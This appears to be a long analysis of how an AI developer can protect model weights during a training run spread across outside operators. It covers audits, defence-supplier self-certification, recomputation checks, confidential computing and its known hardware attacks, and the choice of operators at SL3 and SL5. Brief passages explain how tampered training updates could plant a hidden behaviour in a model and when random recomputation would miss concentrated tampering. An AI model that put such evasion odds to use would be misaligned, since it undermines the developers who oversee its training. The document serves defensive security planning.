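The experiment changed the rules for about half the plants, chosen at random. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

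Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. For particulate pollution, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit when the true figure was 59%, according to the summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new rules made false reports of compliance 80% less likely. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants improved most.

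Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new ones. So the improvement didn't come merely from hiring more honest firms. But the experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

A consortium could copy the design fairly easily. The operators would pay fixed amounts into a fund, and the developer would assign the auditors and have a second firm repeat a fifth of their checks. If an auditor invents ten results, the second firm has an 89% chance of repeating at least one of those checks. The second firm would have to visit soon after the first, because an operator can correct a computer's settings much faster than a factory can replace its filters. Both firms' staff would also become insiders, so they should inspect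 machines only after the developer has removed the weights.

A certificate may not be a good sign if its standard is low, even when the auditors are honest. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites displaying a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. He attributed this to adverse selection. Dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe's requirements were too weak to keep them out. Sites with a seal from a stricter programme, BBBOnLine, were somewhat safer than average. These were consumer websites in the 2000s, so the numbers don't carry over to data centers, but a developer would benefit from asking a certifier how many applicants it rejects.

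### What happened when defence suppliers certified themselves

US defence contracts have long imposed security terms with little inspection. They require suppliers that handle sensitive unclassified information to follow a NIST standard with 110 requirements. At first, the Defense Department let suppliers declare their own compliance. According to *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report on compliance regimes, auditors who examined a sample of suppliers in 2019 found that the suppliers had not consistently put the required controls in place. The failures included missing multifactor login, poor handling of known software flaws and weak protection of the information itself.

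In one confirmed case of a false score, the supplier MORSECORP reported 104 in January 2021 on the department's scale, which runs from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142. MORSECORP didn't correct the record until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena. It admitted these facts in a March 2025 settlement and agreed to pay $4.6 million. A whistleblower had started the case, and no routine inspection had caught the problem in more than two years.

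A theft in Australia shows how far down a supply chain the weak point can be. In 2016, hackers stole about 30 gigabytes of data on the F-35 fighter, other military aircraft and naval ships from an aerospace firm with around 50 employees. Mitchell Clarke of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, described the case at a conference the following year. One person ran all the firm's computers. The hackers got in through a flaw that had been publicly known for a year, and the firm still used default passwords such as "admin" on systems connected to the internet. The hackers had access from July, but the agency didn't learn of it until November.

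The firm had nevertheless obtained approval to handle data covered by US arms-export rules. Clarke said the application was usually two or three pages long and asked only basic security questions. One inspector could probably have found the default passwords in an afternoon. Australian officials described the stolen data as commercially sensitive but not classified.

The Defense Department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), whose current version requires many suppliers to pass an outside assessment. Under the plan, second-level suppliers would need an assessment every three years. The department expected about 35% of its suppliers to need an outside assessor, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025). Subcontractors that handle the same kind of information would also need an outside assessment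 if the main contract required one.

SecurityMetrics' *CMMC Compliance Roadmap* explains that the first phase, which began in November 2025, still relies mostly on suppliers assessing themselves and signing a statement of compliance. The second phase would have generally required outside assessments in new contracts from November 10, 2026. On July 13, the department suspended it while reviewing the programme and asked for comments on its costs for small businesses. BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* describes the pause as temporary and notes that assessors are still working and that the underlying security clause remains in force. Suppliers must therefore still protect the information, but seven years after the 2019 audits, there is still no general requirement for an outsider to check that they do.

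A consortium has only a handful of operators to inspect, so cost is a weak reason to accept self-assessments instead. There is a strong case for inspection even if most operators are honest, because the 2019 failures look more like neglect than fraud.

### Lessons from other industries

Mitch and colleagues reviewed compliance regimes in several American industries, including nuclear power, electricity, chemicals, health care and payment cards. Health care followed the same pattern as defence suppliers. The government at first relied mainly on self-assessments under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, but found widespread violations when it began auditing a sample of organisations.

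HIPAA has also had too few investigators. The law covers more than a million organisations, but between 2010 and 2023 the number of investigators fell by 30%, to as few as 60 at one point, while complaints and breaches rose. FedRAMP approvals took so long that some agencies used cloud services without them. A consortium's contracts can guard against this by making delivery of the weights conditional on the auditors' approval.

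Automated checks need testing too. Shops that accept payment cards must follow an industry standard, and approved companies scan their networks for flaws. Independent researchers found that some scanners missed known vulnerabilities, so shops with serious weaknesses received certificates. A consortium can test its own scanners by deliberately misconfiguring a few machines that hold no weights and checking whether the scanners flag them.

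The payment-card rules are still a useful model for how specific requirements should be. They can prescribe particular measures because shops and banks handle similar data, but they accept an alternative if the company shows that the alternative achieves the same objective. Operators in a shared run also have similar machines and software, so detailed common rules make sense for those. Their buildings differ more, and a rule requiring a fence, for example, is pointless for a data center on the tenth floor. The rules also need regular updates. An independent review found that the US government had not revised its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade.

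Auditors in several of these industries also advise the companies they inspect, which can close gaps faster than penalties do. But an auditor who helped design a control may be reluctant to call it a failure a year later. A consortium could use one firm for advice and another for the formal audit.

Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on actual security to say which type of regime works best. The evidence that self-assessment leaves gaps is much better than the evidence that any particular kind of audit prevents theft.

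### Recomputing part of the work

The developer also needs to verify that the operators did the training as ordered. An operator might skip calculations to save money, or an attacker might alter the updates to plant a hidden behaviour in the model. The developer can look for both problems by repeating a random part of the work on machines it trusts and comparing the results.

The operator sends a digital fingerprint of each result, which commits it to that result. The developer announces which pieces it will check only after receiving the fingerprints, because an operator that knew earlier could do those pieces honestly and cheat on the rest. The operator then hands over the starting weights, the optimizer data and the inputs for the chosen pieces, and the developer runs them again. The developer also checks that each piece of work starts from exactly the weights the previous piece ended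 with, so that nobody can change the weights in between.

If the developer recomputes a random 1% of the pieces and an attacker has tampered with k of them, the chance of missing all the tampering is about

$$0.99^k.$$

The chance that tampering goes undetected is 5% with 300 tampered pieces and 99% with one. The check therefore works well against an operator that cuts corners throughout the run, but an attacker who needs to alter only a few pieces will probably go undetected.

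Checking the run in larger pieces takes less transfer time but makes concentrated tampering easier to miss. At ten seconds a step, a 90-day run has 777,600 steps, and 1% of them is 7,776. If each step checked requires a 3.5 TB transfer that takes 47 minutes, checking 7,776 separate steps would take about 254 days of transfers. If the developer instead checks 1% of the run in blocks of 100 steps, it needs only 78 transfers, which take about two and a half days. But an attacker can then concentrate 300 tampered steps in three blocks, and the developer would miss all of them 97% of the time.

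The checking calculations need about 1% of the run's computing power, so if the operators use 100,000 accelerators, the developer needs about 1,000 of its own. Asking another operator to do the checking would be cheaper, but it would give that operator a second shard.

Two honest runs may also differ slightly, because computers round numbers and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The developer can force both runs to use the same order, which slows them somewhat, or accept small differences, which could let an attacker hide small changes. Recomputation also misses errors that both runs share, such as those caused by a back door in the developer's own software.

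None of these checks can reveal a secret copy of the weights. Copying a file doesn't change the original, so every recomputed result will still match. The machines can have the right settings, and the operator can delete the log entry that recorded the copying. An auditor may find a drive left on site, but can't search everywhere the operator's employees have been.

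## Comparing these measures with cryptographic protection

Contracts, audits, vetting and the choice of jurisdiction make copying the weights less likely, easier to detect or more expensive for the thief, but they leave the weights readable on the operator's machines. Cryptographic protection aims to make the copy unreadable. An administrator who copies an encrypted shard, whether out of greed or on management's orders, gets a file that looks like random numbers.

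Some institutional measures also work only after a theft. In *Smart Contracts*, the computer scientist and lawyer Nick Szabo calls legal enforcement a "reactive form of security", because courts act in response to a breach. He argues that people can reduce their need for it but not eliminate it. Reactive security works less well for stolen weights than for unpaid bills, because no court can recall the weights.

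### Szabo's argument against trusted third parties

Szabo (2001), in *Trusted Third Parties are Security Holes*, argues that a design has a weakness wherever it assumes that an outside party will behave. His main example, from an industry he had worked in, is certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites. The designers of early internet encryption assumed that someone would do this job. Certificate authorities charged several hundred dollars for a certificate, while the encryption software cost a few dollars per user, because software is almost free to copy but checking identities takes people.

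A consortium has similar costs. Sending the training software to a fifth operator is nearly free, but that operator needs its own contract, audits, vetting and custodians.

Szabo also recommends replacing "trusts" with "is vulnerable to", an idea he credits to Alan Karp, Mark Miller and others. In those terms, a developer that trusts four operators is vulnerable to all four and to their administrators, owners and governments.

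One reply is that every system has to trust someone. Szabo agrees, writing that "all security protocols have security holes". He advises designers to list every party they depend on, state what they expect of each, and estimate the cost and risk. He would leave a small hole open if the attack isn't a serious threat in practice. In *Designing Trusted Services with Group Controls* (2000), he also credits traditional businesses with sophisticated ways of deciding how far to trust strangers.

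So the reply is correct, but some arrangements are still safer than others, depending on how many people could betray the developer and what else they would need to succeed. Szabo describes a secure circuit board that lets customers check which program a server is running. They still have to trust the board's manufacturer, but the manufacturer doesn't install the program or run the server. Confidential computing is meant to separate these powers in the same way, between a chipmaker with no access to the data center and an operator who can't change the chip's design.

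### What confidential computing hides from an administrator

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how this works on two generations of NVIDIA chips. The server's main processor, from Intel or AMD, creates a protected virtual machine whose memory the administrator can't read. The GPU then joins the protected area, and all data sent between the processor and the GPU is encrypted and carries a tag that reveals any alteration.

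The GPU also blocks its debugging port and limits the server's management controller to basic information about the card's health. It turns off detailed performance counters because they could reveal what the program is doing. Confidential computing therefore prevents several things that a contract can only forbid, including reading memory and collecting revealing performance data. It can hide the training code and data as well as the weights, which sharding does poorly.

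NVIDIA has encrypted more of the connections between chips with each generation. On Hopper chips, traffic between GPUs in the eight-GPU mode is unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts it, but for at most eight GPUs per virtual machine, while developers may split a large model across 72. Vera Rubin, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among the 72 GPUs and 36 main processors in a rack, according to VentureBeat. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims almost the same speed as without encryption. But NVIDIA's published benchmark of up to 98% of normal speed is for inference, and training may slow down more.

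A consortium also has to protect traffic between racks and between operators. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* leaves the customer to encrypt network connections between applications separately and to arrange secure storage. In a training run, that storage holds the checkpoints.

### Whom the developer still has to trust

The AI security company Irregular explains that the chips still compute on unencrypted weights inside the protected area. The developer therefore depends on whoever designs that area and whoever controls its keys.

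| Party | What could go wrong | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of the GPU and main processor | A design flaw exposes memory, or someone steals the keys that prove a chip's identity | Install fixes quickly; favour designs that outsiders can examine |
| Firmware signer, usually the chipmaker | It signs faulty or malicious firmware, which the chip accepts | Approve only specific versions |
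| Attestation service | It approves a machine that isn't protected | Run its own service and set its own rules |
| Holder of the decryption keys | It releases them to the wrong machine | Keep the keys at its home site |
| The developer's own programmers | Their software writes the weights to an unencrypted file | Review and test the software |

The developer can do the last three jobs itself, though the attestation service may still pass some checks to NVIDIA or Intel. The developer can do much less about the first two. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 study from IBM Research and Ohio State University, calls NVIDIA's system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers had to piece together how the system works before they could test it.

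Hardware protections sometimes have serious flaws. In April 2026, Tom's Hardware reported on research showing that a malicious host could read protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports without physical access. Chipmakers often fix such flaws, as AMD did with a separate one that a malicious host could exploit. Until an operator installs the fix, its administrators may be able to read the model's weights.

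NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are also all American companies. A developer outside the US that worries about the US government can choose operators beyond that government's reach, but would probably still use chips whose makers must obey US law.

### Physical attacks and site security

According to SecurityWeek, researchers showed in October 2025 that people with physical access to the hardware could cheaply defeat the latest Intel and AMD protections, and through them NVIDIA's attestation. The researchers confirmed that software and firmware updates can't fix the flaw used in a similar attack on older hardware.

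Intel and AMD replied that such attacks are outside their products' threat models, the sets of attacks the products are designed to resist. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company doesn't plan a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change the company's position. AMD isn't entirely consistent, though. As an extra precaution, it has fixed another flaw that requires physical access.

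NVIDIA's position is less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur include "basic" physical attacks in the threat model and exclude "sophisticated" ones. But they leave protection of the server's main memory to Intel and AMD, and neither company promises to withstand physical attacks.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model" these products should address. The objection is strong for a consortium, because the operator has constant physical access to the machines. The chipmakers' position is easier to defend for a customer who trusts the guards and technicians and worries mainly about remote administrators.

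Forged attestation is especially dangerous because the developer may send the decryption key in response. The developer should therefore release keys only to machines its own staff have inspected and recorded, and use a different key for each shard.

Vetting and site security remain necessary even with encryption. Remote administrators become less dangerous, while technicians, guards and anyone else who can touch the machines matter more. The developer should concentrate its escorts and cameras on those people.

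Relaxing the other measures would be a mistake, as a rough calculation shows. In the earlier example, four replicas had a yearly risk of 8.7%. If there is a 10% chance that attackers know a usable flaw in the chips, and encryption otherwise works perfectly, that risk falls to about 0.9%. But if the developer spent less on other security because it relied on encryption, and the risk at each operator rose from 2% to 10%, the combined risk would be 3.5%.

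### What current accelerators lack for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues list several gaps between commercial accelerators and the requirements of their draft SL5 standard:

- On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on the protected area of the server's main processor. The draft requires the accelerator to control both itself, so that an attacker who takes over the server still can't read the GPU's memory.
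- Commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. The draft requires protection against tampering wherever data is unencrypted, including the parts of the chip that do the arithmetic.
- Current chips can't stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations into a way of getting data out. Checking each operation separately doesn't solve this.

The draft describes two promising ways to close the last gap. The chip's firmware could accept only an approved sequence of tasks, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Or programmers could merge many operations into larger blocks and verify that the blocks don't leak data, alone or in combination. The draft leaves open whether either method is practical for training.

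Vera Rubin is newer than the chips the draft discusses, but encrypting the links within a rack wouldn't by itself close any of these three gaps. Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop, so a developer has to raise them with chipmakers while a chip is still being designed.

### Five adversaries and six measures

The table shows whether each measure, used alone, would stop the adversary from getting the whole model. "Prevents" means that it would if it worked as designed. "Deters" means that it makes the theft harder, more expensive or riskier, and "detects" means that it helps find either the theft or the weakness a thief would use. The row on shards assumes that each of four operators holds one shard.

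| Measure | Outside criminals | Bribed or aggrieved employee | Operator as a firm | Government with power over the operator | Foreign intelligence service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | No effect: they have signed nothing | No effect: the employer pays the damages | Deters: it risks damages and lost business | No effect: a lawful order overrides the contract | No effect: it has signed nothing |
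| Audits | Detects: inspectors find old flaws and weak passwords | Detects: access records can reveal unusual activity | Deters: it must deceive the inspectors | No effect: it can order staff to keep the secret | Detects: inspectors may find careless traces, but rarely skilled work |
| Vetting and access limits | No effect: they aren't on the staff | Deters: fewer risky people have access, and a second person must approve | No effect: vetted staff can still follow orders | No effect: staff must obey lawful orders | Deters: it is harder to plant or recruit someone |
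| Choice of jurisdiction | Deters: some could face prosecution | Deters: prison is a credible threat | Deters: courts can award damages and order searches | Prevents: a government with no power over the operator can't give it orders | No effect: its officers seldom face a foreign court |
| Shards | Deters: they must break into all four operators | Prevents: one site holds only a part | Prevents: it lacks the other shards | Prevents: it can't compel operators in other countries | Deters: it needs more break-ins but can be patient |
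| Confidential computing | Prevents: copied files and memory are unreadable | Prevents a remote administrator; only deters a technician | Deters: it must attack its own machines physically | Deters: it can use the operator's physical access | Deters: it needs a chip flaw or someone inside |

Choosing a jurisdiction prevents only legal compulsion. If a developer avoids operators in a hostile country, that country's government can still use its intelligence service to steal the model, which moves the government from the table's fourth column to its fifth. No measure in the table prevents that kind of theft.

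Splitting the model into shards does not protect it from a government that has authority over all the operators. It also gives little protection against the developer's own engineers, who may have access at every site.

Shards and confidential computing work well together because they fail in different ways. An operator that defeats the protection on its own chips gets only its own shard, even if the same flaw affects all four operators. A strong attacker could still use that flaw at every site to collect all four shards, so the combination makes theft harder but doesn't rule it out.

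### Choosing among four operators at SL3

Suppose a developer needs to protect its model to SL3, which covers criminal syndicates and insiders. The run needs the equivalent of 100,000 accelerators for 90 days, and four operators offer capacity. The figures are illustrative:

| Operator | Accelerators | Yearly risk of loss | Confidential computing | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: large cloud company in the developer's country | 60,000 | 1% | Yes | Trains rival models |
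| B: data-center company in the same country | 40,000 | 2% | No | Uses an outside repair firm |
| C: public supercomputing center in an allied country | 30,000 | 2% | No | Adds a second government and export licences |
| D: new company abroad | 30,000 | 5% | No | Has administrators in a country the developer excludes |

Admitting more operators shortens the run and so reduces the time at risk. If each holds a full replica only during the run, the chance of an ordinary loss is roughly

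$$\frac{W}{365}\cdot\frac{\sum p_i}{\sum n_i},$$

where W is the work in accelerator-days (9 million here), and $p_i$ and $n_i$ are each operator's yearly risk and number of accelerators. Adding an operator raises the total if its risk per accelerator is higher than the group's. The next table adds a common cause with a yearly chance of 1%. For shards, it also assumes that a tenth of break-ins spread to every operator.

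| Operators | Length of run | Risk with replicas | Risk with one shard each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90 days | 0.98% | 0.32% |
| A, B and C | 69 days | 1.1% | 0.28% |
| All four | 56 days | 1.7% | 0.31% |

With replicas, the developer should choose A and B. With shards, the differences are too small to settle the choice, since the inputs are guesses. The developer should still exclude D, no matter how little its shard reveals, because its remote administrators fail the screening. C would save three weeks, but its government could stop the run, and it would need its own custodians and audits. A reasonable choice is to train with A and B and prepare C as a substitute.

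RAND's benchmarks don't require confidential computing at SL3, so institutional measures can plausibly suffice at this level. Both operators would need the SL3 controls in place, and the developer would need to check them before sending any weights. The arrangement would also need a small vetted group with access, two-person approval, prompt deletion and a right to inspect. RAND didn't test its controls on a training run shared between firms, so the developer should also commission a penetration test of the link between A and B.

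Operator A needs particular care because it is a rival and would hold about 60% of the layers, enough to give it a head start on training the rest. The developer should use A's confidential computing even though SL3 doesn't require it. A could still attack its own machines physically, but it couldn't simply have an administrator copy the memory.

If B can't finish the SL3 controls in time, the developer can wait or use A alone. Training at A alone would take 150 days and put the whole model in a rival's building. The estimated risk is about 0.8%, less than for replicas at A and B, but this only covers A losing the weights by accident or to a thief. It leaves out the possibility that A's management would want them, so I would be more cautious than the figure suggests.

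 A developer that takes that possibility seriously should wait for B.

### The same four operators at SL5

Suppose a later model needs SL5. For that level, Thiergart and colleagues consider a company close to automating AI research and assume attackers comparable to 1,000 experts who can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation. With about 40 custodians across four operators, such an attacker could offer each custodian $25 million, and it would be unwise to count on all of them refusing.

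The developer has to keep the weights at one site. Only operator A offers confidential computing, and the draft's single-facility rule would prohibit a training run shared between operators even if the others offered it too.

A has the most accelerators, but a rival would control the building. B could instead lease a whole building to the developer, which would install and run its own machines there. With 40,000 accelerators, the run would take 225 days instead of 90. The site would also need shielded rooms, double-door entrances and complete isolation from outside networks. Thiergart and colleagues warn that companies can't add such features at short notice, so a new building may be more realistic than a conversion.

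Even a new building wouldn't reach SL5 with today's accelerators. The SL5 Task Force aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. Until then, the developer has to postpone the run or accept lower security.

The other operators could still prepare public training data, but the developer would have to screen any data they returned because it could carry an attack on the model. The draft also protects research code, so the developer couldn't send those operators its confidential experiments.

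The developer needs to choose the security level before training starts. If it trains a model at SL3 and later decides that the model needs SL5, the operators will already have held readable shards, and nobody can prove that they deleted every copy. If tests during training show unexpected capabilities, the developer can stop the multi-operator run and continue training at a single site, but a thief who had already collected all the shards would still have a working earlier version of the model.

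### RAND's design for secure inference centers

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) illustrates what protection against the strongest states requires. It proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running finished models. The design divides each facility into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would give components as few features as possible and verify the most critical components with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs of how a system behaves.

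These facilities would have limited outside connections, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access. RAND accepts that these limits make them unsuitable for many purposes, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It believes organisations could build them now with proven technology, but it recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so the claim still needs a practical test.

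The design covers inference but not training, which is much harder to confine this way. An inference center can keep the same weights and software for months and send out only short answers. During training, the weights change at every step, and engineers may need to change the software when something fails. A run across several operators also needs large transfers in both directions, so diodes would have the same weakness as a cap on outgoing traffic.

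A developer could train its model elsewhere and then move it to a secure inference center. That would protect the model from later theft, but it would do nothing about copies someone had already made during training.
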